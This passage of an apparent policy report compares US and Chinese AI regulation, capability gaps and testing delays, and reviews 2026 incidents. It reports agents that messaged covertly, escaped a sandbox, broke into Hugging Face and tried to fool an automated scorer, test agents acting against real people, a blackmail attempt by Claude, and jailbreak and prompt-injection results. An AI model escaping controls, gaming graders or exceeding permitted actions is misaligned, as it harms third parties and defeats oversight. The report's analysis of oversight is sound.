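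Official Chinese thinking was unsettled. In 2024 TC260 revised a safety standard to mention the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, then removed the reference in a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues also found some Chinese concern about self-replication and escape from human oversight, but American documents discussed both far more.

The two countries also differed on outside audits. American documents described independent examiners as desirable because they might find problems a company had missed. Chinese documents described them as an option for companies that lacked the staff to do the work themselves. Chinese requirements for adversarial testing, or red-teaming, covered AI systems of all kinds, while American ones concentrated on the most powerful models.

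The study was designed to find subjects on which the two governments could usefully talk, so it contains little about areas of weak overlap. These include disclosure, which matters a great deal when comparing an open state with a closed one. The American half is also out of date, because it relied heavily on Biden's order, which Trump revoked. The Chinese half predates all three editions of the safety framework. If the study were repeated today, it might show that China's stated worries about loss of control are stronger than the American government's.

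### Whether the Chinese rules are light or heavy

Zhang argues that China regulates AI leniently on purpose. In her view, the 2023 measures gave the public little protection and mainly signaled to investors, officials and judges that Beijing wanted the industry to grow. The Chinese state makes AI policy, but it also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict. She thinks lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European competitors, which face heavy regulation, and American ones, which face lawsuits.

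She points to what happened after the rules took effect. By January 2024 the CAC had approved more than 40 large language models and related applications. When she wrote, nobody had used the new AI laws to hold a Chinese developer liable for harm. In November 2023 a Beijing court granted copyright to an image that a user had made with AI, and the judge later said such protection would encourage people to use the technology. Ethics reviews depended largely on companies and institutes supervising themselves.

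Sheehan comes close to the opposite conclusion. He wrote in June 2026 that China had spent four years under "the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations", and that its companies had largely caught up with American ones in that time. He credits their success to talent, capital and engineering, but argues that a country can impose heavy pre-release requirements and still compete. The American order that prompted his article set up only a voluntary programme of government testing.

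Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different stages of a product's life. Sheehan is right that a Chinese company has had to do more for the government before launching a chatbot than an American one. Zhang's case is stronger for the period after launch, when an American company has more to fear from private lawsuits. Her evidence stops in early 2024, though, and Chinese courts have since moved in both directions. In March 2026 the president of China's highest court said that judges had allowed a "margin for error" in technological innovation (Dang, *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care*, 2026). That September the court issued its first guidelines for AI disputes, which clarify fault, platform liability and the burden of proof (MLex, *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open*, 2026). They cover harms such as deepfakes,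 misuse of personal data and accidents involving self-driving cars.

Leniency may also be temporary. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises Zhang's account of a cycle in Chinese technology policy, in which the state gives companies room to grow, suddenly cracks down and then relaxes again. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of large Chinese technology companies. A government that accepted such a loss could probably stop a dangerous AI project too, if it learned of the danger in time. Zhang doubts that it would, citing COVID-19 and the property market as cases in which Chinese officials acted forcefully but late.

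Neither author's evidence measures risk acceptance directly, although Zhang noted that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities. China does regulate AI, so American politicians who call it unregulated are wrong, but they could be right that its developers take more risk with powerful models.

### The armed forces

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defence specialists discuss unreliable AI for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many specialists doubted that China's armed forces had the data, networks and testing methods that military AI requires, and some questioned whether commanders could trust systems whose reasoning they did not understand.

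Such articles are useful because people writing mainly for colleagues have less reason than diplomats to reassure foreigners. But the articles don't set policy, and an expert who describes a technical problem may be hoping for money to solve it. Someone who fears that AI will fail in battle is also worried about losing, so they may still want to use it as soon as it works. The articles suggest that Chinese officers are aware of the risks, but they don't establish that the armed forces would hold a system back during a crisis.

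Loss of command could also worry Beijing because the armed forces answer to the Communist Party, and a weapon that its operators might fail to control threatens that arrangement. But the same concern could make AI attractive if leaders came to see machines as more obedient than officers.

Chinese diplomats call for restraint in general terms. China's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2023 that states should "oppose the use of AI to seek military hegemony", while accusing an unnamed developed country of seeking technological hegemony itself. In September 2026 China's deputy UN representative urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. More specifically, China and the United States have agreed to prevent AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons. All these statements are addressed to other governments, and none specifies for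 Chinese commanders what tests a weapon has to pass.

China's record is a poor guide to the risks Russia would take with AI. The United States and China account for most of the world's progress in AI, so the race to build frontier models is largely between them. A state outside that race, such as Russia, could still take serious risks by putting simpler AI into weapons or adapting another country's open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run and alter. Chinese rules on chatbots are not evidence of whether Russia would do so.

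### Checking the documents against conduct

The Soviet Union signed the treaty against biological weapons and still built up a huge secret programme, so a published commitment proves little by itself. The most convincing Chinese documents are those that have burdened Chinese companies. The 2023 measures delayed products and drove some developers out of the field, which no government would do purely for show. The warnings about loss of control have not yet had a comparable effect that outsiders can see.

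In the United States, people can compare official claims with congressional testimony, court filings, leaks and the accounts of former employees. China has few such sources, and its enforcement figures come from the regulator itself. Chinese standards allow companies to hire outside assessors, but Beijing has not proposed the kind of independent monitors inside AI companies that Amodei wants. The absence of known scandals is therefore weak evidence that Chinese laboratories are careful.

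Several Chinese developers publish their models with open weights, so foreign researchers can run and test them, a check that outsiders lacked with Soviet laboratories. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a British government test environment. Such testing can show how a finished model behaves, whatever its developer has disclosed, but not what the developer knew before publishing it or what Chinese companies and the armed forces run in private.

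## Measurements of safety, of the lead and of the time oversight costs

Chinese developers publish many of their models, so government testers can test them on the same tasks as American models. Several groups have also estimated how many months separate the two countries. Those estimates can be used to work out how much of its lead a country only a few months ahead would lose to a testing rule.

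### The same tests for Chinese and American models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which reports two tests of hacking ability.

In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and tries to turn each into a working attack. It earns partial credit for early steps such as making the program crash. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The American models reached the last step, running any code they chose on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3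 never reached it.

"The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company would be harder to break into.

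A low score here is partly reassuring, because a model can't help anyone carry out an attack it can't build. But safety also depends on whether a model refuses, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show which country's models refuse more often. Moonshot also planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing. A weaker model without working safeguards could do more harm than a stronger one behind a company's filters.

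The clearest comparison of refusals is more than a year old. In 2025 CAISI, which is part of the American standards institute NIST, tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

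That is fairly strong evidence that one Chinese developer put less effort into preventing misuse. It is weak evidence about Chinese developers in general, or about the danger of a model escaping its operators' control. Both countries have had incidents related to that danger, since Kimi K3 and OpenAI's agents each got around test controls in the summer of 2026.

CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the outcome. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, responded to the 2025 results by declaring that "American AI dominates". CAISI (2026) took some precautions against bias when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It committed to its benchmarks in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that the Chinese model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks.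 But one of the tests on which DeepSeek did badly is CAISI's own and is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

Developers are biased too. SPAR Research (2026) compared 194 company-reported scores with independent results for the same models and found that the companies' figures were five percentage points higher on average. This gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies, so an analyst should discount both countries' claims by about the same amount.

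### What company scorecards measure

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies rather than models. A panel of experts marks each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing, using published documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba received grades in the D range, as did the American companies xAI and Meta.

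The institute warned against reading too much into the Chinese companies' grades. When it gave DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) failing grades in July 2025, it noted that Chinese companies are less accustomed to publishing such information and have less reason to write their own safety policies because China already regulates AI.

A low grade can mean that a company runs no safety tests, or that it runs them and tells nobody. The panel can't distinguish these cases because it depends on what the company chooses to reveal. Disclosure can also make a company look more dangerous to the public, since no congressman would have asked about Claude's attempt at blackmail if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it.

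The danger of a company's secrecy also depends on what its models can do. If two companies publish nothing, both would get the same mark for information sharing, but the one whose models can take over a corporate network should worry people more. The index is therefore useful evidence of how much a company discloses, and so of how much citizens can check, but it can't establish that a company that discloses less accepts more risk.

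### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the lead start from test scores. CAISI's method comes from school examinations, where statisticians work out the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. Each model has a capability θ (theta) and each task a difficulty δ (delta). The probability p that the model solves the task is

p = exp(θ − δ) / [1 + exp(θ − δ)]

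CAISI estimated models' capabilities by fitting a formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. In the formula, a model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI scaled the scores so that an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model could solve a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

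CAISI measured the gap in months by finding when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. The nearest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, its model matched American models that were only two months old. The individual scores help explain the disagreement.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
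|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

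DeepSeek's report left out the three tests in the top rows, where its model was furthest behind. On the three in the bottom rows, all the models score so highly that there is little room for a gap, so someone who looked only at those rows would conclude that China had nearly caught up.

Estimates from other groups vary widely. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and separately compares closed models with open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla. The most recent figures come from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the Korean newspaper article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (박, 2026), and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under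 threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

| Period or date | China's lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | 4 months (open weights behind closed) | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | 6 to 9 months | David Sacks, in Moriarty |
| June 2026 | 6% in performance, down from 9% in May | *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* |
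| September 2026 | 4 months (Chinese open-weight models) | Tom's Hardware |
| October 2026 | About 3% in performance | China Daily |
| October 2026 | 3 points on Artificial Analysis's index | 박 |
| November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Ahmed |

Sacks's figure was a fair summary of the evidence when he gave it. Estimates from autumn 2026 range from four to nine months and differ on whether the gap is shrinking. China Daily is a state newspaper with a reason to report progress, but Bloomberg's analysts had found the same trend in the summer.

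Part of the disagreement comes from the units. A gap of 3% can represent a few weeks of progress on a hard test or a year on an easy one. Even on a single index, the gap in points may not match the gap in months. Epoch AI put open-weight models eight points behind closed ones in early 2026. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points should take about seven months, but the lag measured by dates was only four months. This may be because a sudden jump by the leader widens the gap in points at once, while the gap in months grows only as time passes. The frontier may also have moved faster than its earlier trend. SPAR Research found that the measured gap between the countries varies almost fivefold with the choice of metric.

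An average can also hide a large gap in one field. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index the day after its release (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*), but it produced no full exploit in the government test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the reason may be distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A model trained this way would learn little about hacking from one that refuses to discuss it. This explanation is plausible but untested.

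The weakness in hacking may not last either. UK AISI tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on individual hacking skills and on simulated networks. Summarising the results in his newsletter, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk during 2026 (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). By October a DeepSeek model was second in a ranking of cybersecurity ability, according to 박.

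All these estimates compare models that companies have released. A laboratory that keeps its best model for internal research could be further ahead than the public scores suggest. In *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), Matt Sheehan compares computing power instead, and puts China's at about a tenth of America's. That ratio can't be converted into a lead in months, because a company with fewer chips can still train one excellent model by using them efficiently. Computing power has more effect on how many copies of a model a country can run and how many experiments its researchers can try at once. America's lead in using AI may therefore be larger than its lead in the best single model.

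### Whether the lead is durable

Abiri argues that a burst of speed cannot produce a lasting lead because advantages in AI disappear within months. He relies on figures from 2024 and early 2025. On the Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's advantage fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 within a year.

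His conclusion is right about any particular model. On CAISI's estimate, a Chinese company matched GPT-5 within about eight months, so any American monopoly on what GPT-5 could do lasted no longer than that. But the United States had built stronger models in the meantime. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and late 2025 was American. CAISI's estimate of the lead in spring 2026 is close to Epoch's average for those years, so the lead in months had not collapsed as the percentages suggested.

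A supporter of the race argument can therefore say that the lead has lasted, though each advantage within it has been brief. Whether that is enough depends on the leader's goal. Staying eight months ahead helps a country sell the best product, or repair its own software before a rival can attack it. But there is no sign yet of a lead so large that the country could stop worrying about its rival. The figures also don't show that light regulation produced the lead, because America had more chips and much more money. Abiri reports that private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI.

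### Whether followers slow down with the leader

If the United States slowed its AI development, China's might slow too. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China* compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls. Chinese companies distil American models, so slower American progress would leave them less to copy. Sheehan says they rely on distillation because they are short of computing power.

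Followers also learn from published research, released models and researchers who change employers, according to Abiri, who notes that 47% of leading AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China. Companies can learn just from seeing that something is possible. Catching up is generally easier than leading because the follower can skip the ideas that failed.

The comparison with a water skier has two weaknesses. A follower eight months behind still has eight months of released American models and papers to learn from, so a short pause by the leader might not slow it at all. Chinese companies also depend only partly on American work. They design their own training methods and publish models that foreign researchers study, and they would presumably do more of this if American progress stopped.

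The effect on China would also depend on what a rule delays. If a company postpones a public release, its rivals cannot distil the model in the meantime, while its own researchers may already be using it. Testing before release could therefore slow the follower about as much as the leader. A pause in training slows the leader's own research immediately but affects the follower only later.

American policy is also making Chinese AI companies less dependent on American ones. Ahmed links the prospect of a nine-month Chinese lag to export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If these measures work, they lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work. But they also mean that a later American slowdown would do less to slow China, so people who want Washington to block distillation can't also assume that Chinese companies will slow down whenever American ones do.

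### What studies of regulation show about delay

Abiri's other target is the assumption he labels "low drag", that safety rules cost enough time to matter. He calls the choice between safety and innovation largely illusory, and draws most of his evidence from other industries:

- Britain's financial regulator let companies try new products in a supervised "sandbox", and authorised them 40% faster than in its usual process.
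- The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years.
- IBM reported that common standards for recording where data comes from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%.
- Environmental rules often led companies to innovate. One review that Abiri cites concludes more modestly that their effects on competitiveness are generally small.

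The first two examples compare a good regulatory process with a slower one. They show that governments can make regulation faster, which is valuable, but a company with no review would be faster still. Even the drug regulator's improved time is longer than most estimates of the American lead in AI. IBM's figure is self-reported and concerns its own office procedure. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

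He acknowledges the costs of bad rules. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. He also relies on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy. Europe's record is therefore poor evidence that regulation alone makes a country fall behind.

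Actual tests of AI models give a better idea of how long testing takes. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after its release, though they described it as preliminary and ran only a few tests. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE-Bot for about six months, but Abiri reports that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once regulators had standardised the paperwork. A government test can evidently take anywhere from a week to as long as the lead itself.

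### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic is the most direct example of a leading company choosing to wait. On 30 November 2026, its CEO, Dario Amodei, revealed that it had delayed its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company postponed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation to set such speed limits for every frontier company, as part of a wider plan, and suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

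The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, so most of the work continues.

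The waiting periods cause much longer delays in the same model. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A separate analysis using the project's model, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), found that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

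A single 42-day delay loses two or three days, while a repeated 14-day delay loses more than a month. Repeated delays accumulate because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Researchers must work with the previous model during every delay, so each new model arrives later. Gould and Bostock still consider the total loss small, since the older model is only slightly worse.

These figures come from one model of a future in which AI does most AI research, and they depend heavily on its assumptions. They do show that a rule's length in days is a poor guide to the delay it would cause. Gould and Bostock write that 60 days of waiting would delay superintelligence by "only" 126 days, comparing this with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes pacing could provide. But if China did not slow down, the same delay would use up about half of an eight-month lead.

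Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that America's lead is "nowhere near that long". The formula for a race without luck gives a similar result. If full precautions took two years, a leader eight months ahead would have a gap of 0.33, and at an enmity of 0.9 it would choose a safety of only 0.37. On this view, a leader could easily spend a month on testing and stay ahead, but no realistic lead is long enough to achieve full safety without an agreement with China.

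### A 30-day test against a six-month lead

An example shows how much the design of a testing rule matters. Suppose an American company finishes training a stronger model every 90 days, and a Chinese rival matches each one 180 days after the American company could have released it. A new law then requires 30 days of testing before every American release. The rival has no testing requirement, and its pace doesn't depend on what the Americans do. The table gives the American lead, in days, on the date of each American release.

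| American release | No test | Next training run waits for the test | Next training run starts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 150 | 150 |
| Second | 180 | 120 | 150 |
| Fourth | 180 | 60 | 150 |
| Sixth | 180 | 0 | 150 |

If training has to wait, each generation takes 120 days instead of 90, so the company loses another 30 days every time. Its lead is gone at the sixth release, about two years after the law takes effect. If the next run starts at once, every model comes out 30 days late but the delays don't accumulate, so the company loses one month of its six-month lead.

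The first result depends a good deal on its assumptions. If the rival slowed by half as much as the leader, the lead would last 12 releases, or about four years. With a seven-day test, the lead would last 25 releases even if training paused for each test. But a company that trained a new model every 30 days, and then had to pause for another 30, would lose its lead within a year. A sensible rule would therefore exempt minor updates.

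The version of the rule that delays companies least lets them use a new model internally during the test. Their researchers lose no time, but the model could escape or damage their work before testing is finished. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a company would file a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. Training of the next version would continue. annawang worries that if training had to stop too, companies would submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate during the wait and cause a sudden jump afterwards.

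The evidence therefore supports Abiri on tests that take days or a few weeks and run alongside further training. These tests use up a small, fixed part of the lead, so premise 3 of the race argument does not hold for them. His broader claim that countries need not give up any speed for safety goes beyond his evidence. A rule that stops training, or keeps new models out of research for months at a time, could use up much of a six-month lead unless Chinese companies slowed down too.

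## Incident reports: what disclosure revealed in 2026 and what followed

Outsiders can test a model once a company releases it, but they can't see what went wrong inside the company beforehand. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) all reported that AI agents had acted against real organisations during hacking tests. The break-in at Hugging Face and AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 are the best-documented cases. They are a practical test of Condoleezza Rice's argument that open societies are good at discovering their mistakes.

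### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network, though nobody had told them to break into either.

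The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published with that account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared software service, and shut it down |
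| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI accepted responsibility ten days after the break-in began and about eight weeks after its own staff first noticed something wrong.

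OpenAI concedes that it could have acted sooner on some of the early signals. Other staff had seen the message board, but the managers who handled the July shutdown either did not know about it or did not grasp its significance. Similarly, engineers who understood the 1977 reactor fault at Davis-Besse never got their warning to Three Mile Island.

OpenAI might have caught the agents without Hugging Face's help, since the 19 July alert concerned its own network. But the intrusion was already public by then, so OpenAI could have kept only its own role secret. The earlier warnings, by contrast, mostly concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about a flaw on 6 July, but the public learned of the warnings only after the later break-in forced an investigation.

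Afterwards OpenAI locked away the model that had driven most of the attack, delayed its largest training runs, restricted internet access and used more computing power to monitor its agents' written reasoning. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omitted the agents' exact instructions and was less technical than the account Hugging Face had published on 29 July.

### What the outside investigators could check

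OpenAI also invited in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. News accounts had described an attempt to steal the test answers, but METR found that the agents already had a way to produce those.

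The investigation had several limits:

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on its own network.
- The questions that METR and OpenAI agreed on covered the agents' conduct and reasoning. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies were any good.
- OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.
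- The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved.

METR also had too much material to read in the time available, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. Agents running on that model had taken part in the attack, and METR warned that it couldn't rule out deception by the model.

METR took no payment except about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and it reports that OpenAI hid nothing else important to its conclusions. The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI went beyond the original agreement by twice inviting the team back and supplying more records. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the fuller records greatly changed the team's understanding (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). If OpenAI had stopped at two days, the independent account would have been less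 accurate, and the public would have had no easy way to know.

Jackson and Ford object that the company responsible for the incident chose its investigators and decided what they saw. METR's team could not judge OpenAI's response. President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island was slower, but it could judge the company and the regulator as well as the reactor.

### The AI Security Institute's own incident

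Days after OpenAI's admission, a government agency had a similar failure. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in an AISI hacking test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to find out what they could do.

AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, began investigating within an hour and published its findings on 4 August. According to Cyber Daily, agents acted outside their permitted limits in 10 of the 122 test runs. They took 19 such actions in all, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, an agent offered malicious code to a software developer, who refused it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

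AISI acknowledged in its technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. AISI sells no AI models, so it had less commercial reason than OpenAI to protect a product. But it was investigating itself, and readers depend on its own count of what its agents did.

It has since begun adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to its tests. It also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

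These cases partly support Rice's argument. Failures that a secretive state might have concealed became public within days or weeks, in enough detail for other developers to learn from them. But a victim, a company's security staff and a government testing agency made the first discoveries. Congress and the press, the institutions Rice relies on, became involved later.

### Inquiries in Washington and Brussels

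By 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, had confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents, according to summaries in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Later that month Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other companies.

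The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power suits cases where a company misleads its customers about safety, but is less suited to cases where an unreleased model, which no customer has used, attacks another business.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

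Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

Both sets of demands became public about 12 weeks after OpenAI's first admission. By then the company had published its own explanation and chosen remedies. The inquiries may still uncover what OpenAI left out, since officials, unlike METR, can insist on answers.

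### Whether European law covers a test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and the incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". A Commission official partly disagreed, saying that the Commission would not police testing but that the law applies once a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares such a model to a virus that escapes from a laboratory.

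Other lawyers think the Act can be read broadly. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company uses internally and never releases. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. OpenAI did inform the AI Office.

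Under the official's test, the Commission would probably have had no power to act in May, June and early July, because OpenAI's agents mostly misbehaved inside the company's own systems. It would have gained that power on about 11 July, when the damage to Hugging Face began. If the agents had attacked a firm with no European business, the Commission might never have gained that power. A rule like this lets a regulator punish a failure but does little to bring near misses to its attention.

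The exemption has a sensible purpose. AISI and OpenAI both switched off safeguards because a test with the safeguards on would have understated what the models could do. If every dangerous test brought legal risk, a cautious company might run fewer and learn less about its models.

### The disincentive to disclose

The companies under investigation are the ones that reported their failures. A competitor that suffered the same failure and said nothing would face no inquiry unless someone else found out. Anthropic has said the FTC's probe could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. OpenAI also faces a lawsuit from a legal nonprofit alleging that the break-in violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

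A little arithmetic shows when silence pays. Let D be what a company expects to lose by disclosing a failure, C what it would lose if outsiders exposed the failure after it had stayed silent, and q the chance that they would. If the company cares only about these costs, it discloses when

D < q × C

If disclosure costs a company $20 million and exposure after silence costs $100 million, staying silent costs less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. That chance was high for the break-in at Hugging Face, because Hugging Face was already investigating, but it was much lower for the warnings in May and June.

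The disincentive has already affected what the public can read. METR admits that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its choices in drafting and redacting its report. It stands by its conclusions, but investigators who depend on companies' invitations have a reason to be lenient.

Defenders of the inquiries can reply that voluntary disclosure was never complete. OpenAI chose the dates and the redactions, and the AI Office found the documents it received inadequate. Independent experts advising the Commission fear that many incidents go unreported. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, has said that nobody should have to rely on companies to volunteer data or invite outsiders in.

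Some companies may gain by disclosing certain failures. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected a publicity stunt, because an agent that escapes a test also makes its developer's models look capable. There is no good evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic staged anything, but disclosures could still be biased if companies hide embarrassing failures while readily publishing impressive ones.

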